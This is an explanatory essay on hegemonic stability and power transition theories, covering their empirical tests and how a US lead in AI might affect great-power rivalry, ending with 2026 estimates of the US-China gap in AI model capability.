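# Artificial intelligence, hegemonic stability and great-power rivalry

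## What does hegemonic stability theory claim, and where does AI enter?

Hegemonic stability theory claims that an open and orderly international system depends on one dominant state and weakens when that state declines. Scholars of international relations call such a state a hegemon. It has far more economic and military power than any other state, and it uses that power to set and uphold international rules. The usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Three Americans developed the theory in the 1970s: the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) recounts that a fourth American, Robert Keohane, named the theory in 1980 but disagreed with it.

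The most capable AI is currently mainly American, with China behind. If AI matters as much to wealth and military power as steam power once did, a lead in it could help the United States remain the hegemon, but it could also unsettle the order that a hegemon is supposed to maintain. Which is more likely depends largely on why a hegemon is supposed to be stabilising, and theorists of hegemonic stability have never quite agreed on that.

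### Kindleberger and the 1930s

Kindleberger had helped to draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that rebuilt Western Europe after 1945, and Cohen describes the theory as, in a sense, the Marshall Plan on a larger scale. In his 1973 book, *The World in Depression*, Kindleberger asked why the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long. He answered that nobody was in charge, because Britain could no longer steady the world economy as it had before 1914, and the United States was able to but unwilling. He concluded, in his best-known line, that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

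He gave the stabiliser three jobs. It keeps its own market open to other countries' goods, even in a slump, when they can sell them nowhere else. It makes long-term loans abroad and lends more when times are bad. In a crisis, it quickly supplies short-term money so that a run on one country's banks does not bring down another's.

Between 1928 and 1931 no country did any of the three, as Kindleberger (1988) describes in *The 1930s and the 1980s*. Long-term lending stopped first, when the New York stock-market boom that began in 1928 pushed up interest rates and cut off loans to Germany, Australia, Argentina and other countries that depended on them. In June 1930 Congress passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff, over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger thought the tariff was a disaster in a deflation already under way, but he did not think it had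 caused the crash. Then in May 1931 a wave of financial failures started in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and back to the United States.

At that point the world needed a lender of last resort, an institution that lends freely in a panic so that people stop selling everything they own for cash. Central banks do this within their own countries, but nobody did it between countries. The Bank for International Settlements was brand new and too small, and the Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means, but both held back because, in Kindleberger's judgement, they had not recognised their international responsibilities. When there are two possible rescuers, each can wait for the other, which may help explain why Kindleberger wanted a single stabiliser.

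### Why one state would pay

The theory's reasoning comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is one that its supplier cannot stop anyone from using and that one user does not use up for others. Kindleberger treated the stability of the world economy as a public good. A state that will benefit whether or not it contributes has a reason to free ride, and if every state does so, no one supplies the good.

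An invented example shows how a hegemon can solve this problem. Suppose a stable world economy is worth 200 a year to all states together, costs 60 a year to maintain, and benefits each state in proportion to the size of its economy. With ten equal states, each gains 20, so none will pay the 60 alone. If one state instead has 40 percent of the world economy, it gains 80. It can pay the whole cost and still come out 20 ahead, while the other states get the remaining 120 for free. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work on collective action supplied the logic, called a group with such a member "privileged". In its simplest form, the theory of hegemonic decline is that the leader stops paying once its gain falls below the cost. If its share shrinks to 25 percent, it gains only 50, so it stops paying the 60 and all states lose the benefits of stability.

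Much of what a hegemon supplies, though, looks less like a public good than a club good, a shared benefit whose members can shut outsiders out. A state can open its market to some countries and close it to others. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, notes that critics had attacked the public-good premise, although she thinks they overstate their case. Crisis lending is selective too. Central banks now do much of it through swap lines, agreements to lend one another their currencies at short notice. The crisis of 2007–2009 showed how much depends on these lines, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Charles Kindleberger, the Dollar System and Financial Crises*. But Kindleberger pointed out in 1988 that the swap network suited a group of rich countries and not Third World debtors, because the lenders could not count on repayment in their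 own currencies. A hegemon that supplies club goods may still hold the system together, but it can choose which countries benefit.

### A generous leader or a forceful one

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. In Kindleberger's benevolent version, the leader contributes more than its share and every state gains, especially small states, which can free-ride. In the coercive version, the leader makes rules that suit itself and uses threats to make other states obey them and share the cost. It might force foreign markets open for the sake of its own security, or threaten to cut off trade and investment unless its partners contribute. Gilpin and Krasner moved the theory towards this version. Gilpin later said, in an interview quoted by Cohen, that Kindleberger saw the United States as pursuing cosmopolitan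 goals, while he and Krasner explained the same behaviour by the national interest.

Real hegemons are hard to put in a single category. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, writes that the United States paid for its world position between 1961 and 1971 partly by printing dollars. Fixed exchange rates obliged its allies to accept them, so in effect the allies lent Washington the money for its troops abroad and the war in Vietnam. The arrangement resembled tribute, but Gilpin adds that most of the allies were willing because it served their own economic and security interests.

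Both versions predict more order with a hegemon than without one, but they differ on how other states will respond. States that get protection and open markets while contributing little have good reason to want the hegemon to stay, while states burdened by rules written in the hegemon's favour will look for a way out and become more able to act as they grow stronger.

### Gilpin on why leaders decline

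Gilpin's larger subject was why no hegemon lasts. He starts from a stable international system, in which no state thinks it would gain by trying to change the existing arrangements. The leading state's costs then grow. It has to pay for armed forces, foreign aid and allies, and the allies pay less than their share because they know it will defend the order anyway, for its own sake. Gilpin argues that in a rich and ageing power, spending on protection and consumption crowds out investment, so growth slows and the costs become even harder to meet. He cites an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that the United States of the 1950s and early 1960s was spending fifty to a hundred times as much, in real terms, as Britain had spent to police its empire in the 1860s, without gaining any more influence.

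Meanwhile, the technology that made the leader strong spreads to other states through trade, foreign investment and imitation, and sometimes because the leader teaches it to them. Gilpin thought governments could slow this diffusion but not stop it, and his examples run from Greek fire, a secret incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire, to the electronic computer. Latecomers also have an advantage, because they can adopt methods that others have already paid to develop and test.

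The result is a mismatch. Borders, rules and prestige still reflect the old distribution of power, and power itself has moved. For the rising state, pushing for change gets cheaper every year. The declining state can try to raise more resources, through taxes or (much better, if it can manage it) through innovation. Or it can cut its costs, and here Gilpin sees three courses:

- fight a preventive war, a war begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later;
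- expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend;
- retrench, by abandoning commitments, sharing them with allies, or making concessions to the challenger.

Britain made concessions to the rising United States in the decades before 1914 and avoided war with it. In Gilpin's reading of history, a great war more often decided which state would dominate, and the winners wrote the new rules.

Gilpin acknowledged that his account rested on generalisations from history that he had not tested. He also conceded that the relative cost of military power had fallen in modern times, which counts against one of his own causes of decline. In 1981 he saw the American order under severe strain, but ten years later the Soviet Union was gone, and Cohen writes that during the 1990s America's lead seemed, if anything, to be widening again. Decline can therefore stall or reverse. Gilpin allowed for this, since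 he thought innovation could rejuvenate an old power, and he expected that whichever economy broke out of the technological stagnation of the 1970s would be the global power of the future. The hope that AI will renew American dominance follows the same reasoning.

### Keohane's reply

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane grants that hegemony often plays an important, even crucial, part in creating international regimes, the agreed rules and institutions through which states handle a common matter such as trade or exchange rates. But he doubts that a regime needs its hegemon permanently. Once it exists, states have their own reasons to keep it, because it gives them one place to bargain, shows who is keeping their promises, and penalizes cheating. A government that raised a tariff in breach of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, risked retaliation by the other members. Keohane therefore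 argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

Keohane also saw no reason in the logic of public goods why a single state must pay. In the invented example, the shrunken leader, with 25 percent of the world economy, gains 50 from stability, and a second state, with 15 percent, gains 30. Together they gain 80 against a cost of 60, and with only two states, each would notice at once if the other stopped paying. Political scientists use the term k-group for the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying the good among themselves even if all the others paid nothing. Kindleberger hoped that the habits of cooperation formed under American leadership might last as a regime of this sort, but he would not predict it.

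Keohane's argument has been little tested because the hegemon remained in place, and he later admitted that the title of his book, *After Hegemony*, had been premature. Scholars have tested the wider theory against two centuries of trade and monetary history, with mixed results. Keohane's argument has a different weakness when applied to AI, because it concerns maintaining institutions that a hegemon has already built, and most international rules for AI have yet to be written.

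### Two things called stability

Power transition theory tries to explain when great wars happen, which the ideas above do not, apart from Gilpin's last step. A power transition is a period when a rising state approaches or overtakes the dominant one, and the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that great wars come in such periods. According to Joshua Goldstein's summary on the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* page, war is most likely when a challenger catches up with or passes the dominant power, and peace is most likely when one side predominates so clearly that a challenge is impractical. The rising state's satisfaction also matters, because a state that is content with the existing order has little reason to fight over it.

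Organski and the hegemonic stability theorists agree that a lopsided distribution of power is safer than an even one, but for quite different reasons. In Kindleberger's account, the hegemon has to act, by lending, importing and mounting rescues. In Organski's, it mainly has to be too strong to attack, so a selfish or idle hegemon could keep the peace as well as a generous one, except that it would leave more states dissatisfied. They also disagree about who starts the war. Organski expected the weaker challenger to be the aggressor, while Gilpin thought a declining leader might strike first and took Sparta, alarmed at the growth of Athens, as his model.

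The two arguments are easy to confuse because both use the word "stability." Kindleberger meant a world economy that stays open and has someone to manage its crises. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, calls a system stable if changes can take place in it without threatening the vital interests of the dominant states and so causing a war among them. Either kind of stability can exist without the other. In the early summer of 1914 the gold standard was working and trade was flowing, but by August the great powers were at war. In 1931 the world economy broke down, but the great powers did not fight one another for at least some years. Kindleberger thought the danger in the early 1930s, and again in 1988, came less from ambitious rivals than from a faltering leader with no successor willing to take over.

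### Four ways an AI lead could matter

An AI lead is one state's advantage over its nearest rival in model capability, computing power, or how widely its economy and armed forces use AI. Under the theories above, such a lead could act in four ways.

AI may make the leading state stronger. Gilpin defined power as military, economic and technological capability, and AI could add to each. If AI speeds up growth, it would also ease the trade-off between protection, consumption and investment that he thought weakened hegemons over time. The size of these effects depends on how large the state's lead is and how fast the technology spreads at home and abroad.

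A stronger state may still be unwilling to lead, as the United States was in 1931. In public goods theory, a state whose share of the world economy rises gains more from order and should be more willing to help provide it. But if AI makes that state less dependent on foreign workers, suppliers and allies, it gains less from an open world. Access to the best AI systems is also a club good, because a company can refuse a customer and a government can block a shipment of chips. The main exception is open-weight models, which come close to being public goods because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

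Other states have a reason to support the leader's position if it shares AI on easy terms. If it instead uses their dependence to extract concessions, or deliberately holds a rival back, the coercive version of the theory applies, and the rival is likely to build its own supply while the leader's partners are likely to hedge.

The fourth way concerns speed. Power used to shift slowly. Gilpin puts British hegemony at roughly a century, and Britain had decades to come to terms with the United States. A sudden jump in AI could leave far less time, which creates what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose a state can hold half of a disputed territory today but expects to be able to hold only a fifth in three years. Its rival can promise to leave it the half, but nothing will bind the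 rival to that promise once the three years are up. The weakening state may therefore prefer to fight now, even though both sides would be better off with a deal that lasted.

Power transition theorists worry about a challenger closing the power gap with the hegemon. With AI, the hegemon may be the state growing stronger, which would widen the gap. Organski's reasoning implies that a wider gap is safer. The commitment problem implies that the situation is more dangerous while the gap is still widening, because the challenger can foresee its relative decline and may decide to fight rather than wait.

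## Does having one dominant state make the world more stable?

Hegemonic stability theory began as a generalisation from only two cases, Britain and the United States. The political scientists Stone, Slantchev and London called it "rather thoroughly discredited" in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008). That is a little too harsh. The theory's logic holds only under assumptions that often fail, but the theory fits the history of trade about half the time. Whether a dominant state makes war less likely depends heavily on which wars one counts.

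### When two states can do the work of one

A k-group, a small group of states that benefits from supplying a public good even if no one else contributes, could replace a hegemon, but it may not manage to act. Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 25 to the world. By Olson's logic, a state that receives half the benefit gets 12.5 and supplies the good alone. If the leader receives only 35 percent and a rival 30 percent, their benefits are 8.75 and 7.5, so neither will pay for the good alone. Their combined benefit is 16.25, though, and if they split the cost evenly, the leader comes out 3.75 ahead and the rival 2.5.

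Each state's payment of 5 achieves nothing unless the other state pays too. A leader that expects the rival to pay will pay as well, because holding back would save it 5 but lose it 8.75. A leader that expects the rival to hold back will keep its money. The rival faces the same choice. So the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither state would gain by switching alone. In one, both states pay, and in the other, neither does. The same costs and benefits support both equilibria, so which one occurs depends only on what each state expects the other to do. Two powers as suspicious of each other as the United States and China could easily end up in the one where neither pays.

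The pair has one advantage over a hegemon. A hegemon's partners can free-ride because they know it will pay regardless, but if either member of the pair free-rides, the good is no longer provided, so the two states share the cost. Supply can also improve if the amount of the good can vary. A hegemon that receives half the benefit adds to the supply only while its half of each addition's benefit covers the cost. Two states acting together would weigh 65 percent of the benefit against the cost, so they would supply more.

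Snidal used simple formal models to reach the same conclusion, that a hegemon's decline may leave the whole group better off and divide the gains more fairly. He argued that the theory requires the good to be truly public and collective action to be impossible, and the second condition is doubtful when only two or three large states have to agree. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) accepted that cooperation can outlast a hegemon, but they thought Snidal had defended the point badly, and they offered a different model.

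Gowa thinks the critics underestimate how hard it is for a few states to cooperate. She draws on the economics of oligopoly, a market with a handful of large firms, in which each firm's best move depends on what the others do and none can see the others' accounts. Governments face the same problem. One that has promised to cut its tariffs can introduce less visible trade barriers, and its partners may take years to be sure that it has. A hegemon willing to provide everything itself does not have to guess what other states will do, a real advantage that the k-group calculation leaves out.

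Critics also asked why a hegemon would want free trade. A country that buys a large part of the world's exports can tax imports to push foreign sellers to lower their prices, and the strongest state has the most to gain from this. Gowa answered that a hegemon deals with the same partners year after year and has a reputation to protect. Britain may also have had little to gain from a tariff. She cites Donald McCloskey's estimate that Britain gave up at most 4 percent of its national income by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff, and Douglas Irwin's estimate of about half a percent in the very short run. Irwin found that Britain gained overall once he counted the tariff cuts its example encouraged elsewhere.

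Her own objection is that the theory leaves out politics. States trade with no government above them, so each has to consider what a partner might do with its gains. This can be a reason not to trade with a rival, though it hardly matters between friends.

### Two centuries of trade

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, compared the openness of world trade with the distribution of economic power from 1820 to the early 1970s. He expected a hegemon to want open trade because it raises the hegemon's income, gives its industries larger markets, and gives it leverage over its partners. A large economy depends less on trade than its partners do, so it can threaten to cut them off with little harm to itself. He added that openness helps a large state grow only while it keeps its technological edge, since open borders also send capital and know-how to its competitors.

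He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade stayed inside regional blocs such as empires. He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and foreign investment, comparing the leader with its nearest rival on each. From these measures he identified six periods.

| Period | Trade | Leading state | Does the theory fit? |
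|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Closing modestly | Britain, starting to slip | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening again | Britain, slipping further | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, the largest economy | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| From 1960 | Still opening | United States, in relative decline | No |

The interwar years are the hardest for hegemonic stability theory to explain. By the 1920s the United States led the world on all four measures of power, yet it raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner offers a partial explanation, which is that the United States may not yet have been dominant enough. In 1928 its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than Britain's, whereas in 1880 Britain's share had been more than twice that of France, its nearest rival. Kindleberger argued that the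 United States was able to lead but unwilling, which would mean that power alone does not produce order.

Even the periods that fit the theory fit it only loosely. Around 1880, at the height of its power, Britain had an economy about four-fifths the size of the American one. It could not persuade or force the United States to open its markets, and American tariffs stayed high for almost the whole nineteenth century. British hegemony produced open trade in the parts of the world that Britain could influence, but these did not include the United States, which later replaced Britain as the dominant power.

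Krasner concluded that trade policy lagged behind changes in economic power. The United States turned to free trade long after it had become the largest economy, and Britain kept to free trade long after its power had peaked. He gave two reasons. Governments make large policy changes only when a catastrophe forces them to, as the potato famine of the 1840s led Britain to repeal its tariffs on grain. Each policy also strengthens the groups that profit from it. British free trade enriched the banks of the City of London and ruined many of the farmers who might have opposed it. A century of American protection instead strengthened the groups that favored tariffs, and congressional committees gave a tariff to nearly any industry that asked. Congress did not hand the president more of the power over tariffs until after the Depression.

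This is good history, but it makes the theory less useful for making predictions. If a state may take anywhere from a few years to half a century to act on its new position, almost any sequence of events will fit the theory. It also means that a state with a commanding lead in a new technology need not behave like a hegemon any time soon.

### Had the hegemon declined?

As the last row of the table shows, trade kept opening after 1960 although American power was falling, and many scholars in the 1980s tried to explain why. Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, doubted that there was anything to explain. He distinguished a state's resources from its control over outcomes. The American share of the world's resources had shrunk, he argued, but the United States was still getting most of what it wanted, especially when security was counted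 along with economics. One reason was that much of what it supplied had never been a public good, since the benefits went disproportionately to the United States itself. The spread of American culture also helped it keep control.

Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, described the theory as the leading approach among American political scientists to economic relations between the rich capitalist countries. They said its opponents found it useful to test their own ideas against. Krasner was still writing about decline in a 1990 conference paper, *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy*.

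Russett's distinction is sound, but the theory has a problem under either definition of hegemony. If hegemony means having resources, the years after 1960 count against the theory. If it means getting one's way, the theory holds up, but it comes close to saying that the world is orderly in the way the hegemon likes whenever the hegemon gets what it likes. Anyone who applies the theory to AI also has to choose whether to measure hegemony by counting chips and models or by whether other governments do what Washington wants.

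### Measuring concentration

Krasner's method relies heavily on the researcher's judgement about where one period ends and the next begins. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, instead used regression analysis on data from the mid-nineteenth century to 1965. He related the level of world trade to conditions one, three and five years earlier, controlling for world income and wars between major powers.

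One of those conditions was whether a hegemon existed, and scholars disagree on when one did. Gilpin dates the end of British hegemony to 1914, while the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein dates it to 1873. Mansfield tried both sets of dates. Every factor in the analysis was statistically significant in only one version, which used Gilpin's dates and a three-year delay. With Gilpin's dates and a one-year delay, the effect of hegemony was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and only after a technical correction.

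His other measure was an index of how unevenly the major powers share their combined capabilities, which include iron and steel output and energy use. The index is the standard deviation of their shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of states. It is 0 if all the powers have equal shares and 1 if one power has everything. With five powers, if one has 40 percent and the others have 15 percent each, the index is 0.25. If the leader has 60 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.5.

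In his 1994 book, *Power, Trade, and War*, Mansfield reported a U-shaped relationship between this index and trade. Trade was high when capabilities were either evenly spread or very concentrated, and lowest in between. Market power is a plausible explanation. Small states gain nothing from tariffs because they cannot move world prices. Several large states can, and do, each try to exploit the others. One very large state may hold back for the sake of its long-term position. If this is right, trade can be open either under a hegemon or in a world with no large states.

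Only four of the observations in Mansfield's trade study fall after the Second World War, so it barely covers American hegemony, which was half of the theory's original evidence. Mansfield also acknowledged that material capabilities are a crude measure of power and that he had not clearly shown how concentration affects trade.

The evidence on international monetary systems is similar. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1989) found that the theory helps somewhat to explain why the gold standard and the early Bretton Woods system (the postwar arrangement of fixed exchange rates) ran fairly smoothly and the interwar system did not, but that much of the other evidence was hard to reconcile with it.

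Nearly all of these studies look at the whole world over time, so they have very few hegemons to compare. *Centers of Gravity* gets more cases by looking at regions. It links the concentration of military power in one state to lower trade costs for every state in the region. The proposed explanation is that weaker neighbours see less point in arming themselves and have more resources for promoting trade. This is a version of hegemonic stability in which the dominant state does not have to do very much.

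### Bigger hegemons, smaller coalitions

Most early models of hegemonic stability theory covered a single decision, but states deal with one another repeatedly and can punish each other for what they did last time. Stone and colleagues modeled these repeated dealings and got results that contradict parts of the theory.

In each round, the hegemon names a level of effort and the coalition of states that should make it. A state of size *w* that makes effort *a* adds *w* × *a*<sup>*b*</sup> to the public good and loses *a*<sup>*c*</sup> itself. All states benefit from the total. Because *b* is below 1 and *c* is above 1, each extra unit of effort adds less to the good and takes more from the state than the last. For example, if *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 1.15, a state of size 0.5 that makes an effort of 2 adds about 0.93 to the good and loses about 2.2.

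The hegemon's size is at most 1 and the smallest useful effort is 1, so no state, including the hegemon, ever gets back more from its own contribution than it puts in. The model therefore has no state that would willingly supply the good alone, as Olson described. Cooperation depends on the hegemon's threat to halt the whole scheme for a number of rounds if any member shirks.

Small states are the most tempted to shirk, because effort is as much of a burden for them as for anyone, but their contributions hardly change the total. The hegemon's threat to halt everything in response is also hard to believe, because punishing a minor shirker this way would hurt the hegemon too. The threat is even less credible when the hegemon is larger, because the scheme can produce more without the shirker. The small states drop out, and the hegemon settles for a few large partners and asks more of them.

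Stone and colleagues simulated 25 types of international system, with 2,000 randomly drawn examples of each, and increased the hegemon's size from about a third to half of the combined size of all the other states. In systems full of small states, the effort the hegemon demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, and the contributors' share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent. In systems with fewer and more equal states, the effort rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the share fell from 62 to 54 percent.

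A hegemon can compensate for its weakness by spending resources to exclude non-contributors, which turns the public good into a club good, or by building institutions that detect cheating sooner. Both options are more useful to larger hegemons. In the model, the very largest prefer exclusion unless it is too expensive. If this also holds for AI, where excluding a customer costs little, the leader should become more selective about whom it shares with as its lead grows.

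The model easily explains cooperation after a hegemon declines, because a smaller leader can sustain a broader coalition. It has more trouble with the late 1940s, when the United States was at its most dominant and yet built institutions open to many countries. Stone and colleagues attribute this generosity to rivalry with the Soviet Union. Washington needed prosperous allies, so discriminating against them would have done too much harm to its own interests.

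The narrowing of the coalition depends heavily on the assumption that every contributor has to make the same effort. If the hegemon could set a separate quota for each country, the best arrangement would include every state. They defend equal effort as realistic because treaties usually set contributions by general rules, such as equal percentage cuts in tariffs. That defense is reasonable for trade rounds but weaker for bilateral deals, in which a hegemon can ask each partner for something different. They also acknowledge that they could not yet verify their prediction that smaller groups cooperate more deeply.

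### One great power and war

Two old schools of thought disagree about whether a dominant state keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists expect fewer wars when power is evenly spread, because no state can count on winning. Preponderance theorists, such as Organski, expect fewer when one state is far ahead. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that both were partly right. Wars appeared to be most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and less frequent when concentration was low or high. The number of major powers and the inequality among them both mattered, and the effect of each depended on the other.

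So the effect of a growing lead depends on how large the lead already is. Moving further ahead should make war rarer if the leader is already far in front, but if power is fairly even, the same gain could move the system towards the middle range, where war is more likely.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the world with only one great power, a situation that political scientists call unipolarity and that Mansfield's data did not include. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that unipolarity was peaceful. Great powers often fight because they disagree about who would win, and after 1991 the answer was clear. The United States led in economic, military and technological power at once, so no other major state could plan on beating it in a war or a long rivalry. The lesser powers also had less reason to compete among themselves, since a far stronger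 state could step in. Any state in Europe or Asia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it worried the United States.

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) replied that the case for a peaceful unipolar world covers only wars between great powers, which cannot happen when there is only one. During the Cold War, a small state at odds with one superpower could seek protection from the other. In a unipolar world it has no such patron and may try to build its own deterrent, perhaps a nuclear one, which could provoke the attack it fears. Small states may also fight one another more freely when no great-power ally restrains them. Monteiro pointed out that the first two decades of unipolarity made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country had spent at war.

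The two arguments are compatible, since Wohlforth explains why strong states did not fight each other and Monteiro explains why they fought weak ones. Both rest on little evidence, because there has been only one unipolar period and it was short. The long American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq owed much to the attacks of September 2001 and to decisions that another president might not have made. The great powers also did not fight one another directly on any large scale in the last decades of the Cold War, when there were two superpowers. Nuclear weapons may explain the peace in both periods.

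Tests of power transition theory have the same shortage of cases. Organski and Jacek Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) examined the leading states from the 1860s to the 1970s, measuring power by national product. The contenders for first place fought major wars only when one was overtaking another, but about half of the overtakings passed without a war. Overtaking therefore looked more like a necessary condition for major war than a sufficient one, and the result rested on a handful of wars. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counted sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. That count depends on what qualifies as a case, and critics have disputed Allison's choices.

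A more damaging objection is that wars have produced power transitions more often than transitions have produced wars. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino reported this in *Lost in Transition* (2009), and also found that transitions among the great powers have been rare and mostly peaceful. The First World War, for example, did more to put the United States ahead of Britain than any rivalry between them did. It is still reasonable to worry about the danger when one state overtakes another, but there have been too few cases to estimate the probability of war.

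### A version of the theory for AI

Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, try to update hegemonic stability theory. They argue that if the state with the most advanced military AI also maintains or increases its economic size relative to others, conflict becomes less likely in its neighbourhood and spheres of influence, and that conflict becomes more likely when its lead shrinks. Their version covers only war and leaves out open markets and crisis lending, which were the subject of Kindleberger's theory.

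The chapter illustrates the idea with two graphs. One plots the gap between the hegemon's military spending and everyone else's across about a dozen time steps, and marks a danger of war at steps 4, 7 and 10, where the gap narrows. The other compares the AI military spending of an established superpower with that of a rising one and marks the same three steps. The captions describe a "correlation" between spending and the outbreak of war. But the chapter states that the time points are hypothetical, and the curves aren't based on actual countries, years or wars, so the graphs illustrate the claim without providing evidence for it.

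In this account of the theory's older form, no wars should break out while the hegemon is outgrowing other states. Yet the Korean War began in 1950, when the American economy was more than three times the size of the Soviet one by Krasner's figures, a wider gap than in 1937. The account's own closest example is 2017, when Chinese start-ups attracted 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI. The trade war between the United States and China followed soon after, but that is a single coincidence, and the conflict was over tariffs.

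The chapter also includes a finding from earlier work in which Marwala and Monica Lagazio trained an AI model to predict conflicts between pairs of states. War was less likely when the two states were about equally militarised and both knew it. This fits balance-of-power theory and counts against the idea that a wide gap in power keeps the peace.

Ndzendze and Marwala recommend using total military spending as a proxy for military AI in a proper test of the theory. They reason that fully autonomous weapons are a long way off and that the largest economy should have the best military AI anyway. But if economic size already determines who leads in AI, adding AI to the theory changes nothing. Their own figures also count against the proxy. The Pentagon planned to spend about 4 billion dollars on AI research in 2020, roughly half a percent of its budget, while six American technology companies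 were spending 54 billion on research and development of all kinds. A country could fall behind in AI without any visible change in its defence budget, or pull ahead because of work done in private companies.

Arsenault wrote in a 2023 review that the book "only scratches the surface". Her sharpest criticism is of the chapter on realism, the school that explains world politics by states' pursuit of power. In that chapter, the same two writers measure an "AI balance of power" by innovation scores, patents and technology exports. She objects that patents differ enormously in what they are good for, and that nobody can count algorithms the way one counts tanks. Her objection applies at least as strongly to military spending, which combines algorithms and tanks in a single figure.

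## How far ahead is the United States in AI?

In the summer of 2026 the best public American models were about five months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had roughly seven times as much computing power for AI as China. It also attracts far more private investment. China leads in AI publications and citations, installs more industrial robots and generates more electricity. Estimates of the gap between models vary more than estimates of the other measures. During 2026 they ranged from almost nothing to nine months, mostly because analysts measured different things.

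### Months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It uses the models that have taken several benchmarks to work out how hard each one is, much as an examiner could compare two exams using the students who sat both. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. A simple average would not work, because few models have taken every benchmark and strong models soon get nearly everything right on the easy ones.

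The lag is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scores 157.3. One American model had scored 156.2 in February and another 158.6 in March, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The table gives the lag for earlier Chinese models, calculated the same way from Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

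| Chinese model | Released | Score | Record-setting American models just below and above | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

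The gap seems to have narrowed between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, but these figures are imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about four to seven months. Epoch's record also ranges widely, partly because the lag grows each day until a better Chinese model arrives, then drops suddenly.

That spring, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found a longer lag, putting the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its statistical method resembles Epoch's. A model of capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>), so it has an even chance when the two are equal. On a rescaled measure of capability, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving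 a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 times in 100.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to report.

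CAISI is part of the US government, so its finding deserves some suspicion. But it committed to its tests in advance, and Epoch scores DeepSeek V4 slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The two disagree about which Chinese model was best. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, while Epoch gives a higher score to Kimi K2.6, which was released four days earlier. By Epoch's scores, China was about six months behind in April rather than eight.

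### Why a gap of 2.7 percent says little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7 percent. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on the Arena leaderboard and led Dola-Seed-2.0, the top Chinese model, by that margin, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

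Arena is a website where people see two unnamed models answer the same question and pick the answer they prefer. It scores models much as chess federations rate players, so only the difference between two scores matters. The American model's lead here was about 39 points, which means users would prefer it in about 56 of 100 comparisons (1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56). If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the model would still win about 56, but its lead in percentage terms would shrink to 1.6 percent.

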